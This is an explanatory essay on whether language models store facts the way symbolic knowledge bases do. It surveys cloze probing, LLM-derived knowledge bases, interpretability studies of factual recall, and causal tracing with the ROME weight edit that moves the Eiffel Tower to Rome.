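# Whether facts stored in language models match symbolic representations such as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome)

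## What are the two things being compared?

Symbolic AI programs and large language models store facts in very different ways. A symbolic program, the dominant kind in AI's first decades, holds a fact as an explicit expression, such as in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris), that a person can read in the program's file. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. It will complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it contains only billions of numbers, so nobody can open it and find that expression. The question is whether the model holds the same representation as the symbolic program in a less legible form, or something of another kind that happens to give the same answer.

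The usual example puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome because of an experiment. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made a small calculated change to the weights of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, after which it placed the tower in Rome. Hardly any text puts the tower there, so the new answer must come from the edit, whereas a model that answers "Paris" may be repeating a phrase that occurred thousands of times in its training text. Meng and colleagues wrote the fact they wanted to insert as (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. They used this notation to describe their task, and whether it also describes anything inside GPT-J is a separate question.

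### A knowledge base small enough to read

The philosopher John Haugeland gave the symbolic approach its nickname, Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. Haugeland and Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a later interview, discuss it as a name for what was then the dominant approach to AI. A GOFAI system stores knowledge as explicit symbols and reasons by rules over them. Here is a complete one:

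```
in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris)
in(Paris, France)
in(Rome, Italy)

if in(x, y) and in(y, z), then in(x, z)
```

The first three lines are triples, each stating a relation between a subject and an object. The last line is a rule, and its letters are variables, blanks that any name can fill. Together, the lines form a knowledge base, which is a store of triples or logical sentences that a program can query and update.

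Suppose a user asks for every w such that in(Eiffel-Tower, w). The program compares that pattern with the stored lines, finds the first match and returns Paris. Then it tries the rule. With x as Eiffel-Tower and y as Paris, the rule applies if a stored line starts in(Paris, …). The line in(Paris, France) does, so z is France, and the program also returns France even though nobody entered in(Eiffel-Tower, France).

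Asserting a fact adds a line, and retracting it deletes that line. Once someone asserts in(Louvre, Paris), a query about the Louvre returns Paris and, through the same rule, France. To change the tower's recorded location, an operator retracts in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) and asserts in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). The next query about the tower returns Rome and Italy, while queries about the Louvre still return Paris and France.

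Updating a symbolic program can leave it inconsistent. If the operator adds in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome) without removing in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris), the program will put the tower in both cities and both countries, because no rule here forbids a building from being in two places. And if the program had earlier saved in(Eiffel-Tower, France) to avoid deriving it again, that line will remain after the update unless the program also records which facts it derived from which. Real symbolic systems need this kind of bookkeeping, so perfect consistency would be the wrong standard for a language model.

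The rule works because the same symbol, Paris, appears in two different lines, and the program can match one occurrence to the other. Position also matters, because in(Paris, Eiffel-Tower) contains the same symbols as in(Eiffel-Tower, Paris) but makes a different, false claim. The program would go through the same steps if G0047 replaced Eiffel-Tower throughout, so the spelling of the names makes no difference. What makes either symbol stand for an iron tower in France is a separate problem, which Mollo and Millière (2023) raise again for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

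The best-known attempt to build a large knowledge base is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand, as millions of logical sentences. Cyc's language can express more than triples can, but a person can still find the sentence that states a given fact.

### What a transformer has in place of lines

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of how one works. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. In the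 notation of Meng and colleagues, one layer does this:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

Attention moves information between positions. In models of the GPT family, it mixes information from the current and earlier positions, giving the most relevant ones the most weight, so the vector at "Tower" comes to depend on the "Eiffel" before it. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability that each token in the vocabulary, such as "Paris", comes next. The program uses these probabilities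 to choose a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

The numbers in the matrices are the weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time to make the token that actually comes next in the training text more probable. After training they stay fixed, so the model uses the same weights for every prompt. The vectors $h$, $a$ and $m$ are activations. The model computes them anew for each prompt and does not use them after processing that text.

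In a knowledge base, the line that stores a fact on disk between queries is also the line the program matches when a query arrives. A transformer divides these roles between its weights and its activations. While the model answers a question about frogs, its activations presumably carry nothing about the Eiffel Tower, but the weights that would produce "Paris" are still there. Anyone who claims that the model represents the tower's location therefore needs to specify whether they mean something lasting in the weights or something momentary in the activations. The same weight matrices also process "Eiffel Tower", "Louvre" and "frog", and there is no obvious boundary between the numbers for one fact and those for another.

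### One fact, two carriers

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical or computational item that represents something, from its content, which is what the vehicle represents. If a librarian writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" on an index card and also records the sentence as data on magnetic tape, the ink and the magnetised patches are different vehicles with the same content.

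Function, the third matter, is what a system does with the vehicle, including the inferences it draws from it. If the librarian consults the card and a computer reads the tape, and both answer the same questions and accept the same corrections, the function is the same too. If the tape were locked in a drawer for good, it would no longer do anything, though most people would still take it to be about the tower. Content can also change while the vehicle stays the same. Paris, Texas, has its own Eiffel Tower, and a card with exactly the same words in that town's tourist office is about that tower and that town.

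With these distinctions the question about the language model becomes three questions.

*Same parts* concerns vehicles, the physical structures that carry a fact. A difference in material wouldn't matter much, since the card uses ink and the tape uses magnetism. Both have separate pieces for the tower, the relation and the city, in an order that shows which thing is in which. In the model, we would look for separate items of this kind. We would check whether whatever represents Paris in this fact is also used in the fact that Paris is in France, and whether anything records which item fills which role.

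*Same use* means that the model can do the same things with facts as the small knowledge base. The knowledge base lets users query, add and retract facts and infer new ones by rule, and one can check whether the model has a counterpart for each operation. For example, after an edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a model that uses the fact in the same way would also put the tower in Italy and still put the Louvre in Paris.

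To have the *same meaning* as the triple, a state of the model must be about the tower and where it stands, as the triple is supposed to be.

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. The card and the tape have the same content in different materials, and the Texan card has the same words but different content. Some philosophers hold that a representation's use fixes its meaning, so for them the last two questions have the same answer. In much of the disagreement about whether language models "contain facts", one side is asking about parts and the other about use, although they appear to be arguing about a single question.

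### Language models as knowledge bases

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea that a language model might do the job of a knowledge base. They took facts already stored as triples, turned each into a cloze test (a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___"), and checked which word the model ranked first. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill in the missing object. They tested models of the time on about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, and on smaller collections.

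The best model was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters and was trained to fill gaps in text. It ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. A conventional pipeline scored 33.8%, but Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to express the facts and did not count most of its mistakes about which entity a sentence concerned. On a collection of birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, BERT-large scored 10.5% and the pipeline 7.6%.

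This was a striking result in 2019 because nobody had trained BERT to store facts. But always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, so a good part of the 32.3% may reflect what answers to such questions tend to look like. BERT-large did well where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with capitals (74.5%), and very badly on birth dates (1.4%). Its wrong answers were often of the right type. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it ranked Rome first, with the correct answer, Florence, scoring almost as high. For the origin of Hamburg Airport's name, it ranked "Hess" first and "Hamburg" fourth. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have got its correct answers from words that often occur together, without understanding the sentences.

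A cloze test can only find facts that the tester has already listed. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected facts without such a list. They asked GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's small commercial model, for triples about the engineer Vannevar Bush. They then had the model pick out the named entities among the objects, such as MIT, and asked for triples about each of those, repeating the process to a depth of ten steps. The crawl took 27 hours, and the project cost $3,500 including trial runs. The resulting knowledge base, GPTKB, has 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. Each correct triple cost about a hundredth of a cent, compared with an earlier estimate of two to six dollars for knowledge bases built by hand.

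To check the quality of the triples, Hu and colleagues had a second model compare a sample of 1,000 with web search results. It judged 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. They kept the name "knowledge base" because the field uses it, but considered "belief base" equally appropriate.

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the exercise with the larger GPT-4.1 for $14,000 and again got about 100 million triples, covering 6.1 million entities. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked a sample of these triples and found 75% true, another 5.5% plausible and nearly 20% false. The shares of true and false triples were both higher than in the first version, and the true share more than doubled. The most likely reason both rose is that the judging model applied the label "plausible" far more sparingly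 the second time, which makes the two sets of percentages hard to compare. The larger model was probably still better, since web searches in a 2024 side test confirmed 78% of the triples from GPT-4o and only 38% of those from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and Ghosh and colleagues knew of no comparable extraction from any other model.

### What the output leaves open

Researchers built GPTKB from GPT-4.1's answers. It is a knowledge base, since a program can query it and anyone can add a rule to it, but this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 has a knowledge base inside it, because much of GPTKB's form came from the people who made it. The prompt asked for triples, and in the first version an OpenAI feature forced the answers into a fixed format. GPT-4o-mini produced 788,000 different relation names, including instanceOf, isA and InstanceOf, and a clustering program merged these into 567,000.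 The prompt also included guidance on how many triples to return, which seems to partly explain why 860,000 entities have exactly 10 and 66,000 have exactly 50.

The answers also vary from one run to the next. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the Vannevar Bush request 100 times. It returned about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and about 38 in another 32. Within the first group, the sets overlapped by only 0.67 on average, counting exact matches, though some of the other triples were paraphrases. No single list is therefore an exact copy of whatever GPT-4o-mini stores about Bush, whereas an ordinary knowledge base returns the same entries for the same query until someone changes them.

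Marriage makes a good test case, because if A is the spouse of B then B is the spouse of A. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of spouse triples have their mirror image. That alone doesn't distinguish the model from a symbolic system, since a knowledge base without a rule for symmetry would have the same gaps. Ghosh and colleagues then took 100 spouse triples whose mirror image was missing and asked GPT-4.1 for it directly. The model gave the right name 9% of the time, gave no name 13% of the time, and made one up in the remaining cases, whereas a knowledge base returns nothing when a triple is missing. This is evidence of a difference in use, at least for this relation and this model, but it doesn't settle the question of parts.

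Good answers wouldn't settle that question either. An interviewer could extract thousands of triples from a tour guide without learning anything about how her brain stores them. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that converses intelligently by looking up every reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Its output could match a GOFAI system's exactly, even though it contains no rules or reusable symbols. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally such tables, because they produce text that was absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Ruling out the table still leaves many other possible mechanisms.

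How the models learn doesn't settle the matter either. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict the next one. Such training might or might not produce something with the structure of a triple. Finding out requires access to the weights and activations, which OpenAI does not give for GPT-4.1, so researchers have done most of this work on open models such as GPT-J, which are smaller and several years old.

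## How does a transformer recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?

Suppose a GPT-family model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". It predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, "of". Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so the vector at "Tower", several positions earlier, cannot depend on the words "is in the city of". The model therefore processes the subject without any information about the question, and a later step must carry a result from "Tower" to "of".

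Most later work starts from the account that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-J and a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,200 factual prompts for each model, all of which it completed correctly. Applied to the tower, their account goes like this:

1. Early layers gather the tokens of the name into the vector at "Tower" and add a large amount of information associated with the tower.
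2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position.
3. In the upper layers, attention picks out the attribute that fits the relation from the tower's vector and writes it to the last position, where it becomes the prediction.

### Blocking the paths

Only attention moves information between positions, so if blocking it between two positions ruins the answer, information needed for the answer was moving between them. Each attention layer has several heads, each with its own weights that determine which positions it reads and what it copies from them. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to a chosen group of earlier positions by setting it to zero in every head, across a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. They then measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

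Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation still arrived first when the prompt had a different word order, so the sequence doesn't simply follow the order of the words.

Information can get around such a block because it may already have moved between the same two positions in a lower layer. The test is therefore better at finding routes the model needs than at ruling routes out. It also measures something different from causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used to decide where to edit. Causal tracing tests which internal states can restore a damaged answer.

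### What the vector at "Tower" contains

Geva and colleagues examined the information in the vector at the end of a subject's name by passing it through the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token probabilities. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "throws". They then measured what share of each subject's top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. In the upper layers, this share came close to 50%. Before the first layer, it averaged only 19% in GPT-2 and 29% in GPT-J, even when measured on the best-scoring token of each name, so the layers add much of the information.

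Most of it comes from the early MLP layers. When Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that position in GPT-2, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

The measure is loose because it counts words associated with a subject, whether or not they are true of it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's vector gave "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A vector for the Eiffel Tower could score well by yielding many words related to Paris and France, without recording that the tower is in Paris.

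### MLP layers as key-value memories

Three years earlier, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had proposed a way to understand how MLP layers could add such information ("feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer). If $k_i$ stands for the $i$-th row of the layer's first matrix, $v_i$ for the $i$-th row of its second and $f$ for the nonlinear function between them, the layer's output is a sum over many small entries:

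$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

The product $k_i\cdot x$ is large when the input vector $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $k_i$, which Geva and colleagues call a key. In their model, the function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer multiplies the vector $v_i$, the value, by the resulting coefficient and adds it to the residual stream.

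The vector at "Tower" might score 3 with a key that responds to Parisian landmarks, 1 with a key for tall structures and −2 with a key for baseball teams. The layer would then add three times the landmark value, one times the tall-structure value and nothing for baseball. In the small knowledge base, by contrast, the pattern in(Eiffel-Tower, w) either matches a line or doesn't.

Apart from some constant terms, the formula holds for every MLP layer of this kind, even one with random weights, so it doesn't show whether the entries work like memories. To test this, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 entries in each layer, and sampled 160 keys. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them.

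The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to meaning, for example to television shows or to one thing being part of another. In the upper layers, the value's top token also sometimes matched the token following the training passage that most strongly activated the key. This happened in up to 3.5% of entries, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

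These results don't suggest that each fact has its own entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's entries, or hundreds at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every entry in it, so that token ranked first only when the entries were summed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the formula to introduce MLP layers, and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of what they do.

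### Getting the city out

The vector at "Tower" now encodes Paris along with much else. To find which layers bring the answer to the last position, Geva and colleagues (2023) converted each layer's contribution to that position into tokens. In GPT-2, for 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer contributed a vector whose top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The attention figure fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the relation's tokens.

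Attention did more than copy the most prominent item in the subject's vector. The eventual answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector, out of some 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but ranked first in the attention output. Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights alone linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. A search for the weights that hold the tower's location would therefore have to include the attention heads as well as the MLP layers.

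How complicated is the step from the tower's vector to the city? Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations a very simple formula approximates it:

$$o \approx W_r\,s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector at some middle layer, and $o$ is the vector at the last position, from which the model produces its answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ depend only on the relation $r$. If "is in the city of" behaves this way, the same matrix that maps the Eiffel Tower's vector to Paris will map the Colosseum's vector to Rome. Hernandez and colleagues estimated $W_r$ without training it on correct answers. For each of eight example prompts for a relation, they calculated how small changes in $s$ would change $o$. They then averaged the results and scaled them by a constant, because the estimates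 tended to be too small.

Hernandez and colleagues tested their linear formula on 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, and counted only examples that the model completed correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched the model on more than 6% of them. The formula tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

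A formula can predict a model's answers without describing anything the model uses, so they also tested whether they could change the answers by inverting the formula. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and "Cat Stevens plays the" with "guitar". They used $W_r$ to calculate what to add to Miles Davis's vector so that the formula would give "guitar", added it, and checked whether GPT-J also answered "guitar". For the relations they examined in detail, such edits worked about as well as replacing the first subject's whole vector with the second's. This is good evidence that the directions in $W_r$ matter to the model's computation, at least for the relations where the method works.

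The formula also shows that a model's vector for a subject can contain the information needed for the true answer even when the model outputs a false one. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time for the model to complete. Across 11,891 of these prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the relation's formula to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

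$W_r$ summarises the combined effect of many layers, and nobody has found a single matrix in GPT-J's weights that equals it, so there is little reason to treat it as the model's own symbol for the relation. Such a matrix also works for fewer than half of the relations tested. Researchers are still studying which relations can be decoded this way, as in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026).

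### An answer that adds up

Measuring what each component contributes gives a more complicated account. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because the residual stream is a sum and its conversion to token scores is nearly linear, they could estimate how much each head and MLP layer added directly to each token's score. Their prompts included "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of".

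Some heads attend almost only to the subject and raise the scores of things associated with it. Others attend almost only to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, in this case countries, whatever the subject is. Several heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of the whole class of possible answers. Any one of these contributions might leave the right answer tied with others or behind them, but the right answer is the only one whose score they all raise.

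With invented scores, the city version of the prompt would look like this:

| Source of the contribution | Paris | France | Rome | iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads reading "Eiffel Tower" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads reading "in the city of", and MLP layers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The clearest evidence is that the subject heads act even when their contribution is irrelevant. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head still raises the score of "basketball". Similarly, the relation heads' outputs do not depend on the subject. If they did, the model should have done worse when Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, but on average it did not. The model's high-ranking wrong answers were also of the kinds expected from the table: other facts about the subject, and other members of the right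 class.

This may partly explain why BERT, when tested by Petroni and colleagues, ranked Rome first as the birthplace of a composer from Florence. BERT has a different design, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a model that strongly favours Italian cities and only weakly favours Florence in particular would make that kind of mistake.

Chughtai and colleagues used a small hand-written set of prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, though the correct answer usually ranked first. Their early results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Still, their findings change the third step of the account. In the 2023 version, the last position uses the relation to query the tower's vector for the right attribute. In Pythia, part of the selection happens afterwards, when the model adds together contributions that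 never combined subject and relation.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found a mechanism that looks much more like a program. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is". In GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, certain heads copied "France" itself to the last position, where it became prominent at layer 9. A late MLP layer then pushed the vector towards "Paris", which overtook "France" at layer 10. Lv and colleagues compare this to calling a function, get_capital(X), with France as its argument. They report the same pattern in models up to the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2.

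The division is imperfect even here, because one of the heads that copied the country also turned some countries into their capitals on its own. The main test used only 15 countries, and the capitals of well-known countries are among the most regular kinds of fact. Models may well use this route for some facts and the extraction route for others, or both at once.

The roles of attention and MLP layers also differ between families of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated the earlier kinds of experiment on GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, factual associations were more concentrated in attention than in the MLP layers. The stages above therefore describe some well-studied models, but the transformer architecture doesn't require them.

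### Why the enrichment step resisted explanation

The studies so far show that early MLP layers add "Paris" to the tower's vector, but not how the weights get from the name to the city. In a series of posts from late 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain this for a simpler case, the sports that 1,500 athletes play. In Pythia 2.8B, they isolated a block of five MLP layers, containing about 50,000 neurons (here, key-value entries), that reliably produced the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name. They could not explain how the block did this.

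The team came to think that there might be little to explain. Explanations usually break a computation into steps whose intermediate results mean something. For example, a network that classifies images can detect edges first, and edges are useful for many different pictures. Memorising facts has no such intermediate results, because knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. The features available to the network before it has found the answer are either specific to one person, such as being Michael Jordan, or shared but unhelpful, such as having the first name George. The team did find first names preserved all the way through the block, but this revealed little about how the block found the sport.

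On this view, each neuron amounts to a table with a number for every athlete, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and the block's output is the sum of these tables. Training finds tables whose sum is high for the right sport and low for the others. This description is exact, but any single neuron's table need not be meaningful.

The argument applies fully only to pure memorisation, and the team accept that recalling athletes' sports is not a pure case. The last token of a name allows a better guess at the sport than knowing nothing, and the name's cultural origin may help too. They call such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb, and recalling the Eiffel Tower's location is presumably one of them, since the name is French. The team may also have missed some tidy organisation of the facts. They ruled out specific hypotheses, but each had similar alternatives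 that were harder to test, and they saw no efficient way to search through them all.

A transformer and a symbolic system can both return a fact without meaningful intermediate steps. The knowledge base returns Paris for the tower only because someone typed that line. But an operator can point to the line, and it concerns only the tower, whereas in Pythia the answer for one athlete comes from a sum over neurons that also contribute to the answers for the others.

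### Facts in a shared matrix or in the subject's own vector

Theorists have approached the problem from the other end, by asking how a network could store facts efficiently and then checking whether trained networks do so. One long-standing idea is the associative memory. Give every subject a vector $e_s$ of length one and every object a vector $o_s$, and add up all the facts for one relation in a single matrix:

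$$W=\sum_s o_s\,e_s^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the tower's vector gives a sum of the stored objects, each weighted by the similarity between its subject and the tower. With enough dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so the tower's similarity to every other subject is close to zero. Its similarity to itself is one, so the result is approximately the vector for Paris. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) sets out a version of this formula in which probabilities weight the terms. The formula shows how all the facts can be stored in the same numbers and still be retrievable, which would explain why nobody can isolate the weights for a single fact.

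*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes two constructions from 2025 that show how many parameters this kind of storage takes. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed random vectors can store every fact if its number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of subjects times the number of relations. Dugan and colleagues showed how to build an MLP that stores the facts of a single relation with about as few parameters as information theory allows. Both results establish that such networks are possible, but not whether language models learn anything similar.

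Ravfogel and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which the subject's vector carries the answers. In the simplest version, the tower's vector has one block of numbers for each relation, such as a block that encodes Paris for the city and another that encodes France for the country. The MLP stores none of these facts. It uses the relation to select the matching block and suppress the rest. The total number of parameters is about the same as before, but the facts are now stored in the subjects' vectors, and the MLP can be small.

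Researchers trained one-layer transformers on invented facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations and answers assigned at random. When the models could learn their own vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise all the facts. When the vectors were random and fixed, memorising the facts for 16 relations took 512 dimensions. As predicted, a separate linear map for each relation could recover its answer from the learned vectors.

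In the most convincing test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, made up a completely new set of facts, and replaced its subject vectors with new ones that encoded those facts in the format the model had learned. The frozen MLP, which had not been trained on the new facts, got a substantial share of them right. An MLP that had stored the old facts as key-value entries could not have done this.

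The errors also fit this account. In models with too few dimensions, the blocks have to overlap, so the MLP should sometimes let the wrong one through. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, between 78% and 84% of errors gave an answer that was true of the subject under a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. An equivalent error would be answering "France" when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

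It is less clear how much of this applies to real language models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple readout maps, on five models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. On facts from a public benchmark that three of the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The best layer was about three quarters of the way up. Such a probe shows that the answer is present in a simple form, but not that the model retrieves it the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues say they confirmed the mechanism causally only in their small models.

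In the small models, each subject is one token, so its vector is simply stored. A real name like "Eiffel Tower" consists of several tokens, and the model has to build the vector from them, probably in its early and middle layers. Even if the geometric account is right about how models read facts out, it does little to explain this enrichment step, which the DeepMind team also failed to explain.

### Compared with looking up a triple

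Many symbolic programs keep one record for each subject, with a slot for each relation. To find the Eiffel Tower's city, such a program fetches the tower's record and then reads the city slot. Recall in a transformer is closer to this than to searching a list of triples. The enriched vector is like the record, and extraction is like reading the slot. As in a query, the answer depends on both the subject and the relation. Where linear decoding works, one map serves many subjects, just as one slot name serves many records. The capital-city mechanism in GPT-2 small is even closer to a symbolic operation, since it takes the country as something like an argument and a later layer converts it into the capital.

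The model assembles the record anew each time the name appears, before the relation comes up in the text, and the record contains loosely associated words as well as facts. Dividing the record into slots is an idealisation based on small trained models. In large models, it is at best a good approximation for some relations.

Transformers recall the tower's city partly by adding up scores for possible next tokens, which a lookup doesn't do. Some of these scores support every city, including Rome, while others support words associated with the tower, such as France and iron. A sum of scores always has a highest entry, so the transformer produces a next token even when its training text never mentioned where the subject is, whereas a lookup returns nothing if no stored line matches.

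## What changes when a model is edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome?

To move the Eiffel Tower in the small knowledge base, an operator replaces one line and leaves the others unchanged, because the fact is stored separately from the rest. The edit to GPT-J looks like the same operation on a neural network, but it could also just force the model to output "Rome", regardless of where "Paris" was coming from.

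Meng, Bau and colleagues first looked for the internal states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They then changed weights at that location to test whether they could change one fact without changing others. They describe this work in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the later version of the paper that introduced the edit.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing damages the model's answer and then tests which internal state can repair it. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it takes three kinds of run:

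1. *Clean run.* The model processes the prompt normally. The researchers save all its activations and note the probability of "Paris".
2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model now has only a blurred subject to work with, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. *Restoration run.* They repeat the corrupted run, but at one position and one layer they overwrite the vector with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual, and the researchers note how much of the probability comes back.

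The score for the restored state, called its indirect effect, is the difference between the last two results:

$$\text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

If the noise cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one vector raises it to 0.5, that vector has an indirect effect of 0.4. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which states matter for the answer.

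Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Vectors at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the top layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP layers' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6.

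The researchers also ran the test with the MLP layers at that position frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so restoring it seems to help only because the MLP layers above process it. They concluded that middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output properties of that subject. This fits the enrichment step that Geva and colleagues described a year later. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

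### The ROME edit

Tracing only concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues devised Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the weights of these layers store facts. ROME changes the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP layer. They treat $W$ as an associative memory like the one in the previous section. The layer's first matrix and nonlinear function produce a key vector $k$, which is the input to $W$, and the layer adds the output $Wk$ to the residual stream.

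To move the tower, they first need its key. They run texts ending in "Eiffel Tower" through the model, read the key at "Tower", and average it over 50 random openings, because the preceding words alter it a little. Next they need a new value, $v$. They search by gradient descent for an output at "Tower" that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Eiffel Tower is a". The penalty is there to keep the tower a tower. Finally, they write the pair into the matrix:

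$$W'=W+L\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top},\qquad L=\frac{v-Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix, and $v-Wk$ is the gap between the desired output for the tower and the layer's current output. The matrix $C$ is the sum of $k_jk_j^{\top}$ over many keys $k_j$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. It shows which directions other keys tend to point in, and multiplying by its inverse, $C^{-1}$, turns the update away from those directions. The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. $L$ is a column, and a column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

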